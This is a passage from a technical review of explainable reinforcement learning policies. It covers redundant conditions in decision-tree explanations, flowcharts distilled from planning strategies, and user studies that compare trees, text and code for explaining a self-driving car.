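Bashir and colleagues recruited all 93 participants through the mailing lists of two computing science departments, and all had some programming experience. Many were close to beginners, since the MicroRTS group rated their own skill at an average of 1.78 on a scale from 1 to 4. Even so, they first read a tutorial on the programming language, which a factory worker would be unlikely to do. The videos also tested their understanding of a whole program, not of one decision.

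Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured readability without any participants. They trained about 40,000 simpler policies of different types to copy neural networks, and rewrote some of them as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a stand-in for the work of following a single decision, and the size of the program as a stand-in for the work of reading all of it. Decision trees did better than small neural networks on time, because each decision uses only one path, but the networks could do better on size. Programs with loops don't fit easily into this method, because the written-out version changes length from state to state.

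Computing time is probably a poor guide to how hard people find weighted sums. A computer multiplies 1.84 by 0.6 almost as quickly as it checks whether 0.6 is below 0.7, but most people take much longer to do the multiplication. Kohler and colleagues themselves cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models that involve equations.

This matters for the scheduling program because both of its tests are weighted sums. *Scheduling That Speaks* treats such sums as interpretable because each weight shows how much a feature counts and in which direction. Bashir and colleagues expect people with general programming experience to find chains of these sums unreadable, although experts might manage small chains with few weights. They did not test this. The bars above avoid the multiplication, but nobody has tested them on people either. Other researchers have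 shown code to lay people in a study of a self-driving car and tested flowcharts of a planning strategy. The ProRL researchers leave studies with people to future work.

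## Why a decision path can list reasons that did not matter

A path made only of yes-or-no tests avoids weighted sums, but it can still mislead a non-expert, because some of its tests may have had no effect on the outcome. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that this is common, and they extended the work in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). Both papers are about classifiers, which sort things into categories, but the same argument applies when a tree picks an action.

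### Two tests where one is enough

The smallest example has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2:

```
x1?
├─ yes: 1
└─ no:  x2?
        ├─ yes: 1
        └─ no:  0
```

Suppose x1 is no and x2 is yes. The path reads "x1 is no and x2 is yes, so the answer is 1". But the answer would also have been 1 if x1 had been yes, so x2 being yes is enough to guarantee it.

Izza and colleagues found this tree in a textbook, where it sorts points on a chart into crosses and circles. It first checks whether a point is higher than 0.73 and then whether it is further right than 0.64. For a point low on the right, the path gives both the low height and the position far to the right as reasons for the answer "cross". The tree labels every point to the right of 0.64 a cross, whatever its height, but a reader of the path could easily conclude that a higher point might be a circle.

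Better training would not solve the problem, because no smaller tree gives the same answers. The 2022 paper proves this more generally for rules that answer 1 if any of m features is yes. Every tree that follows such a rule exactly has a path with m tests on which the result of one test was enough to determine the answer. For example, an alarm might go off if any of ten sensors detects smoke. If only the last sensor the tree checks detects smoke, the path lists nine sensors that detected nothing before the one that mattered.

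Some trees have no paths that list reasons that did not matter. In the motorway tree, the car changes lanes only if the gap is short and the left lane is free, so both conditions are necessary.

### A game of noughts and crosses

One example in the 2022 paper is a tree that predicts whether X won from the finished board in a game of noughts and crosses. OSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, produced it, and its predictions are right 83% of the time.

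```
X in the centre?
├─ yes: X won
└─ no:  X top left?
        ├─ yes: X bottom left?
        │       ├─ yes: X won
        │       └─ no:  X top right?
        │               ├─ yes: X won
        │               └─ no:  X did not win
        └─ no:  X bottom right?
                ├─ yes: X bottom left?
                │       ├─ yes: X won
                │       └─ no:  X top right?
                │               ├─ yes: X won
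                │               └─ no:  X did not win
                └─ no:  X did not win
```

Take a board where X has the two right-hand corners but not the centre or the other two corners. The path runs through all five squares that the tree can test and ends at "X won". Izza and colleagues tried all eight ways of filling in the centre and the left-hand corners, and the answer never changed. Two of the five conditions are therefore enough:

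```
whole path      shortened
-  .  X         .  .  X
.  -  .         .  .  .
-  .  X         .  .  X

X = must have an X    - = must not have an X    . = can be anything
```

The seven tests in this tree amount to the rule that X won if it has the centre or at least one corner on each diagonal. The two right-hand corners are on different diagonals, so they are enough to satisfy the rule. To win a real game with those corners, X also needs the square between them, which the tree never tests. The shortened path therefore guarantees the tree's answer, but that answer may be wrong.

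### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Izza and colleagues define two kinds of explanation. Let s be the current state, s_i the value of feature i in that state, and π(s) the action the policy picks. A set of features X is sufficient if

for every state x: if x_i = s_i for all i in X, then π(x) = π(s)

A set of features X is sufficient if, as long as those features keep their values, the action stays the same however the other features change. A minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

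The second kind is about change. A set of features Y can alter the outcome if

there is a state x with x_i = s_i for all i not in Y, and π(x) ≠ π(s)

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. It lists the features that would have to change together, but not their new values. An altered image shows a complete changed input, including those values.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the features outside it can alter the outcome. So every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every minimal change, and contains only the features it needs to do so. On the board above, removing either of the two X's would change the answer, so the reason must include both.

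If X had all four corners but not the centre, the answer would change only if X lost both corners of the same diagonal. A minimal sufficient reason therefore consists of one corner from each diagonal, so there are four such reasons. (The 2022 paper lists only two, but the other two also meet the definition.) For this board, the tree checks only the centre and the left-hand corners. Izza and colleagues prefer reasons that use only features on the path, which here means the reason made up of the two left-hand corners. A reason that named the right-hand corners would be true, but it would cite squares the tree did not check.

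When the car on the motorway changes lanes, a change to the gap and a change to the left lane are both minimal, and each leads to a different action the passenger might have expected instead. The formula only requires some other action, so a tool that answers "why didn't it slow down?" must search specifically for changes that lead to slowing down.

### Removing conditions one at a time

To shorten a path, the procedure tries to drop each feature in turn. If the tree could then give a different answer, the feature goes back in. Otherwise it stays out. For the board with two X's, this takes five checks:

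| Condition | Could the answer change without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No X in the centre | No | Drop |
| No X top left | No | Drop |
| X bottom right | Yes, if neither corner on its diagonal had an X | Keep |
| No X bottom left | No | Drop |
| X top right | Yes, if neither corner on its diagonal had an X | Keep |

One pass through the features is enough because a feature that is needed when it is tested is still needed after other features are removed. Without this property, a program might have to check all 32 subsets of the five features. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a study of how hard such explanations are to compute, uses the same one-at-a-time test.

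Each check starts at the top of the tree and searches for an ending with a different answer, following every branch wherever the tree tests a feature that the procedure has dropped. For one path, the running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. On a laptop, removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree with one tree-learning tool and 0.29 seconds with another.

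The conditions that remain in a shortened path keep the wording of the original tests. A passenger can therefore read "the gap was under 30 metres" instead of "the gap was exactly 22 metres", and learn more about when the car will do the same thing again.

The procedure does not always find the shortest reason, because the result depends on the order in which it tries the features. One path in the 2022 experiments had ten tests and 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. There can also be too many reasons to show. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) describes a family of trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes in which a single decision has at least 2^r minimal reasons. With r = 10, the tree has 63 nodes and one decision has at least 1,024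 minimal reasons. Whoever draws the diagram has to pick one, and the best choice for a non-expert may be the reason whose features are most familiar, rather than the one with the fewest features.

### How often it happens

For the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two tools. One, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels of tests. The other, ITI, is older and often grew much deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. The 2022 paper gives the same averages for 67 datasets.

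The share of redundant paths varies widely around these averages. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the paths were redundant in a tree that rates cars, but only 1% in a tree that recognizes letters. Across the 30 datasets in the 2020 paper's main results, a redundant path could typically lose about a quarter of its features. That is one or two tests on a path with six, so the noughts-and-crosses path, which loses three of its five, is unusual.

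The 2022 paper reports much larger savings in deep trees, with more than seven unnecessary features for every necessary one. This ratio can overstate the savings because it compares tests on a path with features in the reason, and a path can test the same feature several times. One path for a census dataset has 16 tests, although the dataset has only 12 features. Its minimal reasons have eight features, so at most four features were unnecessary, not eight. Merging repeated tests, as with the two tests of vertical velocity in the LunarLander example, would account for the rest of the reduction from 16 to eight.

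Small, carefully optimized trees also have redundant paths. Six of the eight paths in the noughts-and-crosses tree are redundant, and the 2022 paper lists 24 trees from textbooks and other publications with at least one redundant path each. None of these experiments used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how common redundancy is in trees that choose actions.

### Which version to show

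The whole path shows what the program checked and in what order. Someone looking for a fault needs this, because a broken sensor can send the program down the wrong branch even if the test that used it turns out to be unnecessary for the final action. The shortened path shows what was enough to make the program act as it did, which is probably closer to what a passenger means by "why". The minimal changes show what could have made it do something else.

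A shortened path no longer shows the order of the tests, but this is a small loss for most non-experts because the order is often arbitrary. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, collected all the trees with up to three levels of tests that scored close to the best possible on a dataset. For a dataset about shopping coupons, there were 666 such trees on average. Leaving out those with a final test that made no difference left 136, which expressed only 55 different rules. Because different trees can express the same rule, two people could see different paths for the same decision by what is, in effect, the same policy.

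A reader who sees only the two right-hand corners in the shortened version may wrongly assume that the program never checked the centre. A caption such as "these two squares were enough" is less likely to give that impression than "the program checked these two squares". A diagram could also show the whole path with the unnecessary tests grayed out, which would keep the order of the tests visible.

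Izza and colleagues did not test whether shorter paths help people. The closest evidence comes from the rescue game, where narrated paths had an advantage over plain lists. That advantage may not have come from leaving conditions out, because the language model also interpreted the conditions.

### From trees to other programs

The definitions apply to any policy that always picks the same action in the same state. In the Seaquest program, the submarine fights enemies if the oxygen is fine, some divers are still missing, no enemy is close and no diver is available. Listing all four conditions produces the odd explanation that it fights because no enemy is close. The procedure removes that condition because the submarine would also fight if an enemy were close.

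Removing unnecessary features simplifies the factory scheduler's explanation much less. A feature is unnecessary if the total stays above zero even when that feature takes its least favorable value between 0 and 1. Dropping the feature for uneven machine load lowers the total from 0.663 to 0.268 at worst, so the program would still use the most-work-remaining rule. After that, no other feature can be dropped, so the explanation still needs four of the five features and a weighted sum.

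*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of the field, reports similar redundancy in other models often called interpretable. Going through a tree's branches is a fast way to check every possible state, but the same check is computationally hard for many other models. A program with loops may need a separate check for every possible number of passes, and any value it has stored in memory must count as part of the state.

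The definition also covers states that could never occur. If two features always change together, a condition may stay in the explanation only to rule out an impossible combination. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such links can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons. It proposes definitions that account for them, including some that need only a sample of states. A sample is easier to collect for a complicated program, but the resulting reasons are certain to hold only for the sampled states.

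## Flowcharts made from a learned planning strategy

Nobody has tested the shortened paths from the last section on people, but researchers have run a fairly large test of short rules drawn as flowcharts. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) presents AI-Interpret, an algorithm that copies a policy with a rule made of a few yes-or-no questions. The researchers turned each rule into a flowchart and gave it to people recruited online. They meant the flowchart as a decision aid, so the reader carries out the policy's strategy instead of watching an agent do it.

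### A climb with hidden rewards

In the task, a player guides a monkey up a tree along one of six routes. Each route passes three locations, which the paper calls nodes, and every location hides a gain or a loss in dollars. Before the monkey sets off, the player can reveal any location by clicking on it, at a cost of $1 per click. The player's score is whatever the monkey collects, minus the cost of the clicks. Here is the tree after one click:

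```
top row       -24   ?     ?   ?     ?   ?
                 \ /       \ /       \ /
middle row        ?         ?         ?
                  |         |         |
bottom row        ?         ?         ?
                     \      |      /
                          start
```

The best places to click depend on where the large amounts are. In the first version of the task, the top row hides gains or losses of 24 or 48, and the other two rows hide gains or losses of at most 8. The second version swaps the top and bottom rows. In the third, every location hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10.

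At each step, the policy that AI-Interpret copies either clicks a location to reveal its value or stops clicking. The policy's state is everything revealed so far. Each of the 12 locations is either hidden or shows one of four values, so there are 5^12, or about 244 million, possible states. This is few enough that the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly, without training one by trial and error. AI-Interpret needs only examples of a policy's choices, so it can also copy a policy found by reinforcement learning.

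### From recorded clicks to a rule

The first step is to run the policy and record what it does. Skirzyński and colleagues collected 64 demonstrations for each version of the task. They also wrote a vocabulary of 41 basic terms for describing clicks, such as "is hidden" or "is in the bottom row", and a program combined these into 14,206 yes-or-no tests. Each recorded click then becomes a list of answers to these tests. Because people chose the basic terms, every test has a meaning that someone can put into words, unlike "feature 13" in the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

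The second step sorts the clicks into clusters with similar answers, 18 for two of the versions and 23 for the other. Clustering helps because a good policy may act oddly in a few rare states, and a rule covering every oddity would be long, if one existed at all. AI-Interpret ignores any cluster with less than 2.5% of the clicks and ranks the others by how easily a simple rule could describe them.

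The third step is to look for a rule that fits all the remaining clusters. An existing method called Logical Program Policies builds a decision tree that separates the clicks the policy made from clicks it could have made in the same states but rated lower. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes one and-condition, a set of at most five tests that must all come out as stated. The rule joins these and-conditions with "or", a structure logicians call disjunctive normal form.

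AI-Interpret then simulates 100,000 rounds with each candidate rule and discards rules that score clearly worse than the best one. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest different tests. If this rule earns at least 70% of the policy's average score, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm drops the cluster that is hardest to describe and tries again. It is looking for the largest part of the policy's behavior that a simple rule can describe, but dropping one cluster at a time does not guarantee finding it.

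The rule for the third version of the task has two and-conditions:

```
Click a location if

     it is on the most promising route, counting only
     locations in the bottom and middle rows
     AND it is hidden, with no +10 revealed on its route

OR   it does not pass the first test above
     AND it is hidden, with a +10 revealed on its route
```

In practice, the player explores the lower two rows until a +10 turns up and then checks the top-row locations above it.

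The last two steps turn the rule back into a small tree and its tests into questions. The researchers wrote the questions by hand. For example, they turned the test `is_previous_observed_max` into "Was the previously observed value a 48?" They then adjusted the wording based on participants' preferences and comments in pilot experiments. The flowcharts were therefore partly written by people, and a different team might have written clearer or more confusing questions from the same rules.

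### Following one flowchart

The rule for the first version of the task has a single and-condition with two tests. In the order in which the formula lists them, they give this flowchart:

```
Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?
├─ no:  don't click it
└─ yes: Was the previously observed value a 48?
        ├─ yes: don't click it
        └─ no:  click it
```

"It" is whichever location the player is considering. In the state drawn above, one click in the top row has revealed −24. If the player is considering the next location along, the answer to the first question is yes, because the location is hidden and no hidden location is higher. The answer to the second question is no, because the last value was −24, so the player should click. For any location in the bottom row, the answer to the first question is no, so the player should not click it.

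Suppose the click reveals a 48. The answer to the second question is now yes for every hidden location in the top row, and the answer to the first question is no for everything below. No location leads to "click it", so the player stops clicking and sends the monkey toward the 48.

The same path can explain one of the rule's clicks to someone watching. The location was hidden, it was in the highest row with anything left to reveal, and no 48 had just turned up. This also explains why the click wasn't in the bottom row, but not why it was at that location rather than the one beside it, because the flowchart allows both. The path also omits why the top row matters, so a player could follow the flowchart perfectly without noticing that the largest gains and losses are there.

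In about 18% of rounds, none of the six top-row locations hides a 48. A player who follows the flowchart exactly in these rounds will reveal all six, continue to the middle row because it is now the highest level with hidden locations, and then click through the bottom row until nothing is hidden. Stopping after the top row would give a slightly better average score, about 39.7 instead of 39.2.

### What the short rules leave out

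Skirzyński and colleagues write that all three rules perform almost as well as the policies they copy. That is fair for the first two versions of the task, where the rules average 98% and 94% of the full policy's score. In the third version, the rule averages 7.03 against the full policy's 9.33, or 75%, which is not far above the algorithm's 70% threshold for accepting a rule.

AI-Interpret also accepts or rejects a rule by its score, and the LunarLander trees showed that a similar score does not mean similar actions. It may also have discarded whole clusters of the policy's behavior to reach a short rule. If the click being explained came from one of those clusters, the flowchart could lead to "don't click it" for that click. Checking the flowchart against the policy's click first, as with the LunarLander trees, would catch such cases.

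Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether clustering was needed by running the search without it on four types of planning problem, the three above and one more. Logical Program Policies on its own has to fit all the demonstrations at once. A second version, Binary-Interpret, discards half of the demonstrations at random when the search fails. AI-Interpret found simple rules that scored well for all four types, while the version without clustering did so reliably for only one.

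For the first version of the task, AI-Interpret produced the same two-test rule whether it had 8, 64 or 128 demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, Binary-Interpret sometimes found that rule too, but it also produced one with four and-conditions and more than a dozen tests, which would be hard to follow as a flowchart.

### Four experiments with the flowcharts

The first three experiments each used one version of the task. A control group played with its own strategy, and another group had the flowchart on the screen. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

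The researchers measured how well people followed the strategy by click agreement:

agreement = consistent clicks / (consistent clicks + inconsistent clicks)

A click is consistent if the flowchart leads to "click it" for that location. If people stopped too early, the clicks they missed counted as inconsistent. The second measure was the expected score, which is the total revealed on the best route when the player stops clicking, minus the cost of the clicks. Hidden locations count as zero because their gains and losses average out, so luck affects the expected score less than it affects the actual score.

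| | Large amounts in top row | Large amounts in bottom row | All rows alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 157 | 146 | 119 |
| Median agreement, without and with flowchart | 46.6%, 74.1% | 44.7%, 65.7% | 33.5%, 54.0% |
| People with agreement above 80%, without and with | 9%, 48% | 9%, 37% | 0%, 25% |
| Median expected score, without and with | 33.25, 36.80 | 22.85, 24.45 | 4.00, 6.20 |
| Average score of the short rule | 39.17 | 28.47 | 7.03 |
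| Average score of the full policy | 39.97 | 30.14 | 9.33 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three experiments. Scores rose significantly in the first and third, but the small difference in the second could be due to chance. People in the second experiment probably had less to learn from a flowchart, because looking at the bottom row first is obvious.

The table also shows how many people did not follow the flowcharts closely. The rule in the second experiment has only one condition, which is to click any hidden location in the bottom row. Even so, fewer than four in ten people reached 80% agreement. Some may have misread the flowchart, and others may have understood it but preferred their own judgment, and click agreement does not distinguish between these cases.

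People in the third experiment also had much more help. Both groups practiced answering the kind of question used in the flowchart, with feedback, until they got at least 75% right or had done ten rounds. During the test, the flowchart group answered the questions one at a time on the screen. The session took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the first experiment. The researchers excluded 30 of the 149 people they recruited because those people needed four or more attempts at one of the quizzes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well someone would understand this flowchart at first sight.

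The groups were also paid differently. The control group earned more for a higher score, while the flowchart group earned more for following the flowchart. The flowchart group's higher agreement is partly to be expected, since its members were told and paid to agree. Their higher scores are better evidence that the flowcharts helped, because they were not paid for scoring well.

The fourth experiment compared the flowcharts with a more common way of teaching, telling people how they did. After the monkey's first move, the feedback group saw either "Good job!" or a message with the direction they should have taken, followed by a delay that was longer for worse mistakes. The flowcharts improved people's decisions significantly more than this feedback did.

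The feedback was not a very strong alternative to the flowchart, because it was based on where the monkey went, while the strategy is about where to click. A player who clicked exactly as the best policy would have could still get a penalty if a location not worth revealing happened to hide a large gain. The experiment shows that people do better with a written strategy than with feedback from which they have to work out the strategy themselves, but it did not compare the flowchart with the same strategy in another format.

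The four experiments show that many people can act on a short flowchart made from a policy, which has not been shown for most explanation methods. None of them tested whether people could say why an agent had made a particular choice, or predict its next click without the flowchart, so the experiments don't show whether those people could explain one of the policy's decisions to someone else.

### Instructions instead of questions

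The same research group later found that step-by-step instructions were a better format than its flowcharts. A player uses one of these flowcharts to check a click they have already thought of. If the answer is "don't click it", the player has to think of another location and start again. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) compared the two formats, using the strategy for the version of the task with all rows alike.

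The researchers replaced each test with a color, so people only had to recognize a location's colors. Half of the 42 participants got the flowchart. The others got two sentences of instructions, written by hand by the researchers, to click locations with green and orange until they found a +10 and then those with blue and pink. Average agreement was 68.8% with the flowchart and 85.2% with the instructions. People took 31.6 seconds per round with the flowchart and 21.0 seconds with the instructions.

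This experiment also shows that people can follow a strategy well without knowing what it is for, so agreement with the strategy proves little about understanding. The researchers hid the purpose of the task. Participants thought they were entering a passcode to visit another planet, and nobody told them that the numbers were rewards.

Encouraged by the result, Becker and colleagues wrote an algorithm, DNF2LTL, that turns a rule into instructions automatically. It finds the order in which the and-conditions apply in the demonstrations and what ends each stage, then uses a dictionary to put the instructions into words. For choosing a mortgage, the monkey rule became "Click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet", to be repeated until all of them were visible or the lowest possible rate had appeared. For planning a road trip, the same rule became an instruction to look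 up the most distant hotels first. These instructions stop once the distant options run out, so they avoid the extra clicks that the flowchart required.

People still had to write the dictionary, and the researchers chose its wording by testing which version people followed most closely. The automation therefore removes the need to write new text for every rule, but people must still write a dictionary for each subject. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) uses a similar approach to describe strategies that people devised themselves, and reports that the automatic descriptions were about as understandable as ones written by humans.

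In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 55 people the instructions as optional advice and gave 54 others no advice. People with the advice chose the cheapest mortgage in 80.7% of rounds, compared with 46.8% for those without it. They also planned cheaper road trips, although only about half of their clicks matched the strategy. The experiment had no flowchart group.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people understood the reasons for the advice or simply followed it. They suggest that future studies ask people why they followed a strategy and test whether they understand why it works.

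## A self-driving car explained by tree, text or code

Becker and colleagues compared formats by how well people carried out a strategy. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) compared four formats by how well people predicted what a self-driving car would do next, which a passenger may want to know. They gave 231 people, recruited online, the same highway-driving policy as a decision tree, as one of two kinds of text, or as code.

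### Training a tree without copying a network

The researchers chose these formats with a particular kind of policy in mind, a decision tree that reinforcement learning trains directly. Training usually works by many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward. An ordinary tree does not suit this, because moving a threshold from 30 metres to 30.1 usually changes no decision, so training cannot tell which direction is better. A differentiable decision tree replaces each yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1:

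yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − c)))

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the state's features, c is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer switches from 0 to 1 around the threshold. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives an example with four features and two actions, here called A and B. The features are x1 = 0.1, x2 = 0.4, x3 = 2 and x4 = −0.3, and α is 1.

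```
x3 above 3?                           yes: 0.27
├─ yes: 0.6 x2 + 0.5 x4 above 0?      yes: 0.52
│       ├─ yes: B                     share 0.14
│       └─ no:  A                     share 0.13
└─ no:  x1 + 0.5 x2 above 1?          yes: 0.33
        ├─ yes: B                     share 0.24
        └─ no:  A                     share 0.49
```

Each ending's share is the product of the answers that lead to it. The last ending's share is (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.33) = 0.49. Action A gets 0.62 in total and B gets 0.38. Every ending contributes to every decision, so a tree in this form has no single path to draw.

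After training, a conversion step turns the tree into an ordinary one. Each test becomes a yes-or-no question about only the feature with the largest weight, and each ending keeps only its most likely action. The third test above becomes "x1 above 1?" and no longer uses x2. These simplifications can change the decision. If x1 were 0.8 and x2 were 1, the trained tree would favor B by 0.58 to 0.42, but the converted tree would choose A. The converted tree is therefore a sound explanation only if the car uses it to drive.

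Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how conversion changes average reward. On CartPole, the reward fell only from 500 to 499.5, but on LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. An ordinary tree fitted to the best agent's recorded actions still did much worse on LunarLander than the converted tree, averaging −280.9.

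They also tested readability by asking 15 people to work out what three CartPole policies would do in five states. The policies were a converted tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action), and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it. The paper reports times and ratings but not how often people were right, and the test did not include a description in words.

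### The same policy in four formats

The driving experiment did include words, but its tree was not learned. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, the journal version of the study, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) say they picked the tree from 200 policies that people had written for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Those people filled in a blank tree from a fixed list of tests and actions, so every test had a plain meaning, unlike the tests in the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

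The chosen tree had three full levels, which makes seven tests and eight endings, with three tests on every path. The researchers produced the other formats from it. A template turned the tree into a paragraph, the basic text. The simplified text used easier wording and indentation, and the code was a set of if-else statements. For the much smaller motorway policy, the two texts might look like this:

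```
Basic text
If the gap ahead is below 30 m, then if the left lane is free,
change lanes, otherwise slow down. Otherwise keep going.

Simplified text
When the car ahead is less than 30 m away:
    - change lanes if the left lane is free
    - slow down if it isn't
When it is further away, keep going.
```

All four formats contain the same information. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, they are equally sound and complete, and differ only in how easily they overwhelm the reader.

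### Predicting before and after

Each participant worked with one format. They first watched a one-minute video that ended with the car either crossing a finish line or crashing. The same policy produced both endings. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options such as "move right and speed up". After each answer they rated their confidence. In the second round they did the same tasks with the explanation on the screen, then filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust.

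The main score is the gain in confidence-weighted accuracy:

score = Σ (c_after × r_after) − Σ (c_before × r_before)

Each sum covers the four questions. The value of r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c runs from 0.2 (not confident) to 1 (extremely confident). Someone who first answers a question wrong with confidence 0.6 and then right with confidence 0.8 gains 1.4 points. The 2023 paper mixes up "before" and "after" in defining r, but the 2022 and 2024 versions both define the score as a gain.

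Everyone had an explanation in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. This does not affect comparisons between formats, because everyone had the same practice.

### Better predictions with the tree, better ratings for text

| Comparison | Measure | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text | Correct predictions, out of 4 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
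| Tree over basic text | Correct predictions, out of 4 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Tree over simplified text | Score, from −8 to 8 | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Code over simplified text | Score, from −8 to 8 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Simplified text over tree | Rated usefulness | 29.1 | 12.5 |
| Simplified text over code | Rated usefulness | 47.6 | 12.5 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The usefulness figures are on a transformed scale, so 29.1 can't be read as points on the questionnaire.

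An extra correct prediction out of four is a large effect. One likely reason is that a reader of the tree can ignore half of what remains after each test, whereas a reader of the text has to work out which sentences still apply. Becker and colleagues found that written instructions worked better than a flowchart, but their participants had to carry out the steps of a strategy in order, while predicting the car's move means finding the one branch that fits the situation.

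Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable than trees or code, even though it helped them less. The conclusion about trees rests on one comparison, in which people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. People rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the code, and the researchers report no difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats. The researchers suggest that this may be because the simulation did not make people feel what was at stake in relying on the car.

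People who saw the car reach the finish line had a better attitude toward the system than those who saw it crash, but they did not predict its moves any better. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners also made no difference.

### What the result means for non-programmers

Experience with computer science affected which format helped, so the tree's lead may not apply directly to non-experts, even though only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that simplified text gave people with little experience relatively better scores than the tree (by an estimated 2.16 points) or code (by an estimated 1.44). This probably means that the tree's and the code's leads over simplified text were smaller by these amounts for people with little experience.

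The size of the remaining lead depends on which people the 2.52 points in the table describe. If they are an average over everyone, the tree would still be about 2.1 points ahead for people with little experience. If they describe people with experience, the tree's lead for everyone else would be 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points, which is close to nothing on a scale from −8 to 8, and code would have no lead.

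The papers do not explain how the researchers coded experience, but the second reading fits the numbers better. With about 58 people per format, an average over everyone could have a standard error of 0.37 correct predictions only if nearly everyone got either four right or none. A standard error that large is much more plausible for a comparison within the small experienced group. The number of correct predictions shows the same pattern. In the 2022 report, people with little experience accounted for 1.01 of the tree's 1.26-prediction lead over simplified text and 1.04 of its 1.14-prediction lead over basic text.

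The headline result therefore probably comes mostly from people with some computer science experience. For non-programmers, the tree may have been only slightly better than text, or no better. The average for each format among people with little experience would settle the question, but none of the three reports includes it, and the journal version repeats the same estimates.

The more programming experience people had, the smaller the advantage they gave text over code when rating usefulness. Some people with little programming experience found the code discouraging, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task. Another wrote that the code made them second-guess their first answer.

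If non-programmers predict about equally well with a tree and with simplified text, giving them the format they prefer should reduce their accuracy little, if at all. For people with experience, the ratings are a poor guide to how well they predict with each format, which supports Gyevnar and Towers's argument for judging explanations by what people do with them.

### No marked path

Every format described the whole policy, and none marked the branch that applied to the clip. Participants had to judge the traffic from the video and then find that branch. A wrong prediction could mean that they had misread the tree or misjudged the positions of the other cars.

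Some of the participants' comments concern this step. One person who struggled with the tree wanted "animated instructions on the original video" to show the rules, which would connect each test to the part of the scene it refers to. Another said the tree had helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision. A reader of the simplified text complained that it used separate statements for left and right where one sentence would have done. Lay people in research on classifiers have asked for a marked path, which would remove most of this searching, but in a prediction task the researchers would have to hide the path's last box.

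In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by asking people to judge advice instead. Thirty people, mostly university students, directed a simulated car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a program suggested a turn and gave a reason as a sentence, a map highlighting parts of the view, or a decision tree with the path to the suggestion highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and people could recognize them because the reason mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and the suggestions came from a route planner, not a learned policy.

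People liked the sentences best and the trees least, and they took longest to decide with the trees. They accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with highlighted maps, while the trees did not differ significantly from either. The one advantage of the trees was that people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. The researchers think a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong last time. People may also have been more careful simply because they read more slowly.

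The tree was not popular even with its path highlighted, though the study did not test a tree without highlighting. The study also found no sign that people did best with the format they preferred. In a second experiment, with 60 people, the program chose a format for each junction. People accepted more wrong advice when the program considered only whether they had said they wanted to see a format again than when it also considered the mistakes they had made with each format.

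## Diagrams of a classifier's decision about a person

In the driving study, people had to find the branch that applied to each clip themselves. Lay people in research on classifiers have asked for diagrams that mark the relevant branch for them. When a decision tree classifies people, for example by their risk of heart disease, its tests use facts about their lives, some of which they may be able to change.

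### Twelve kinds of explanation on cards

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people recruited through public libraries, community centres and online message boards around Vancouver. The participants were 19 to 73 years old and had no technical knowledge of artificial intelligence, machine learning or data science. The interviews covered four tasks in which someone might rely on AI: pricing a house, checking their own risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to tell birds apart for an exam.

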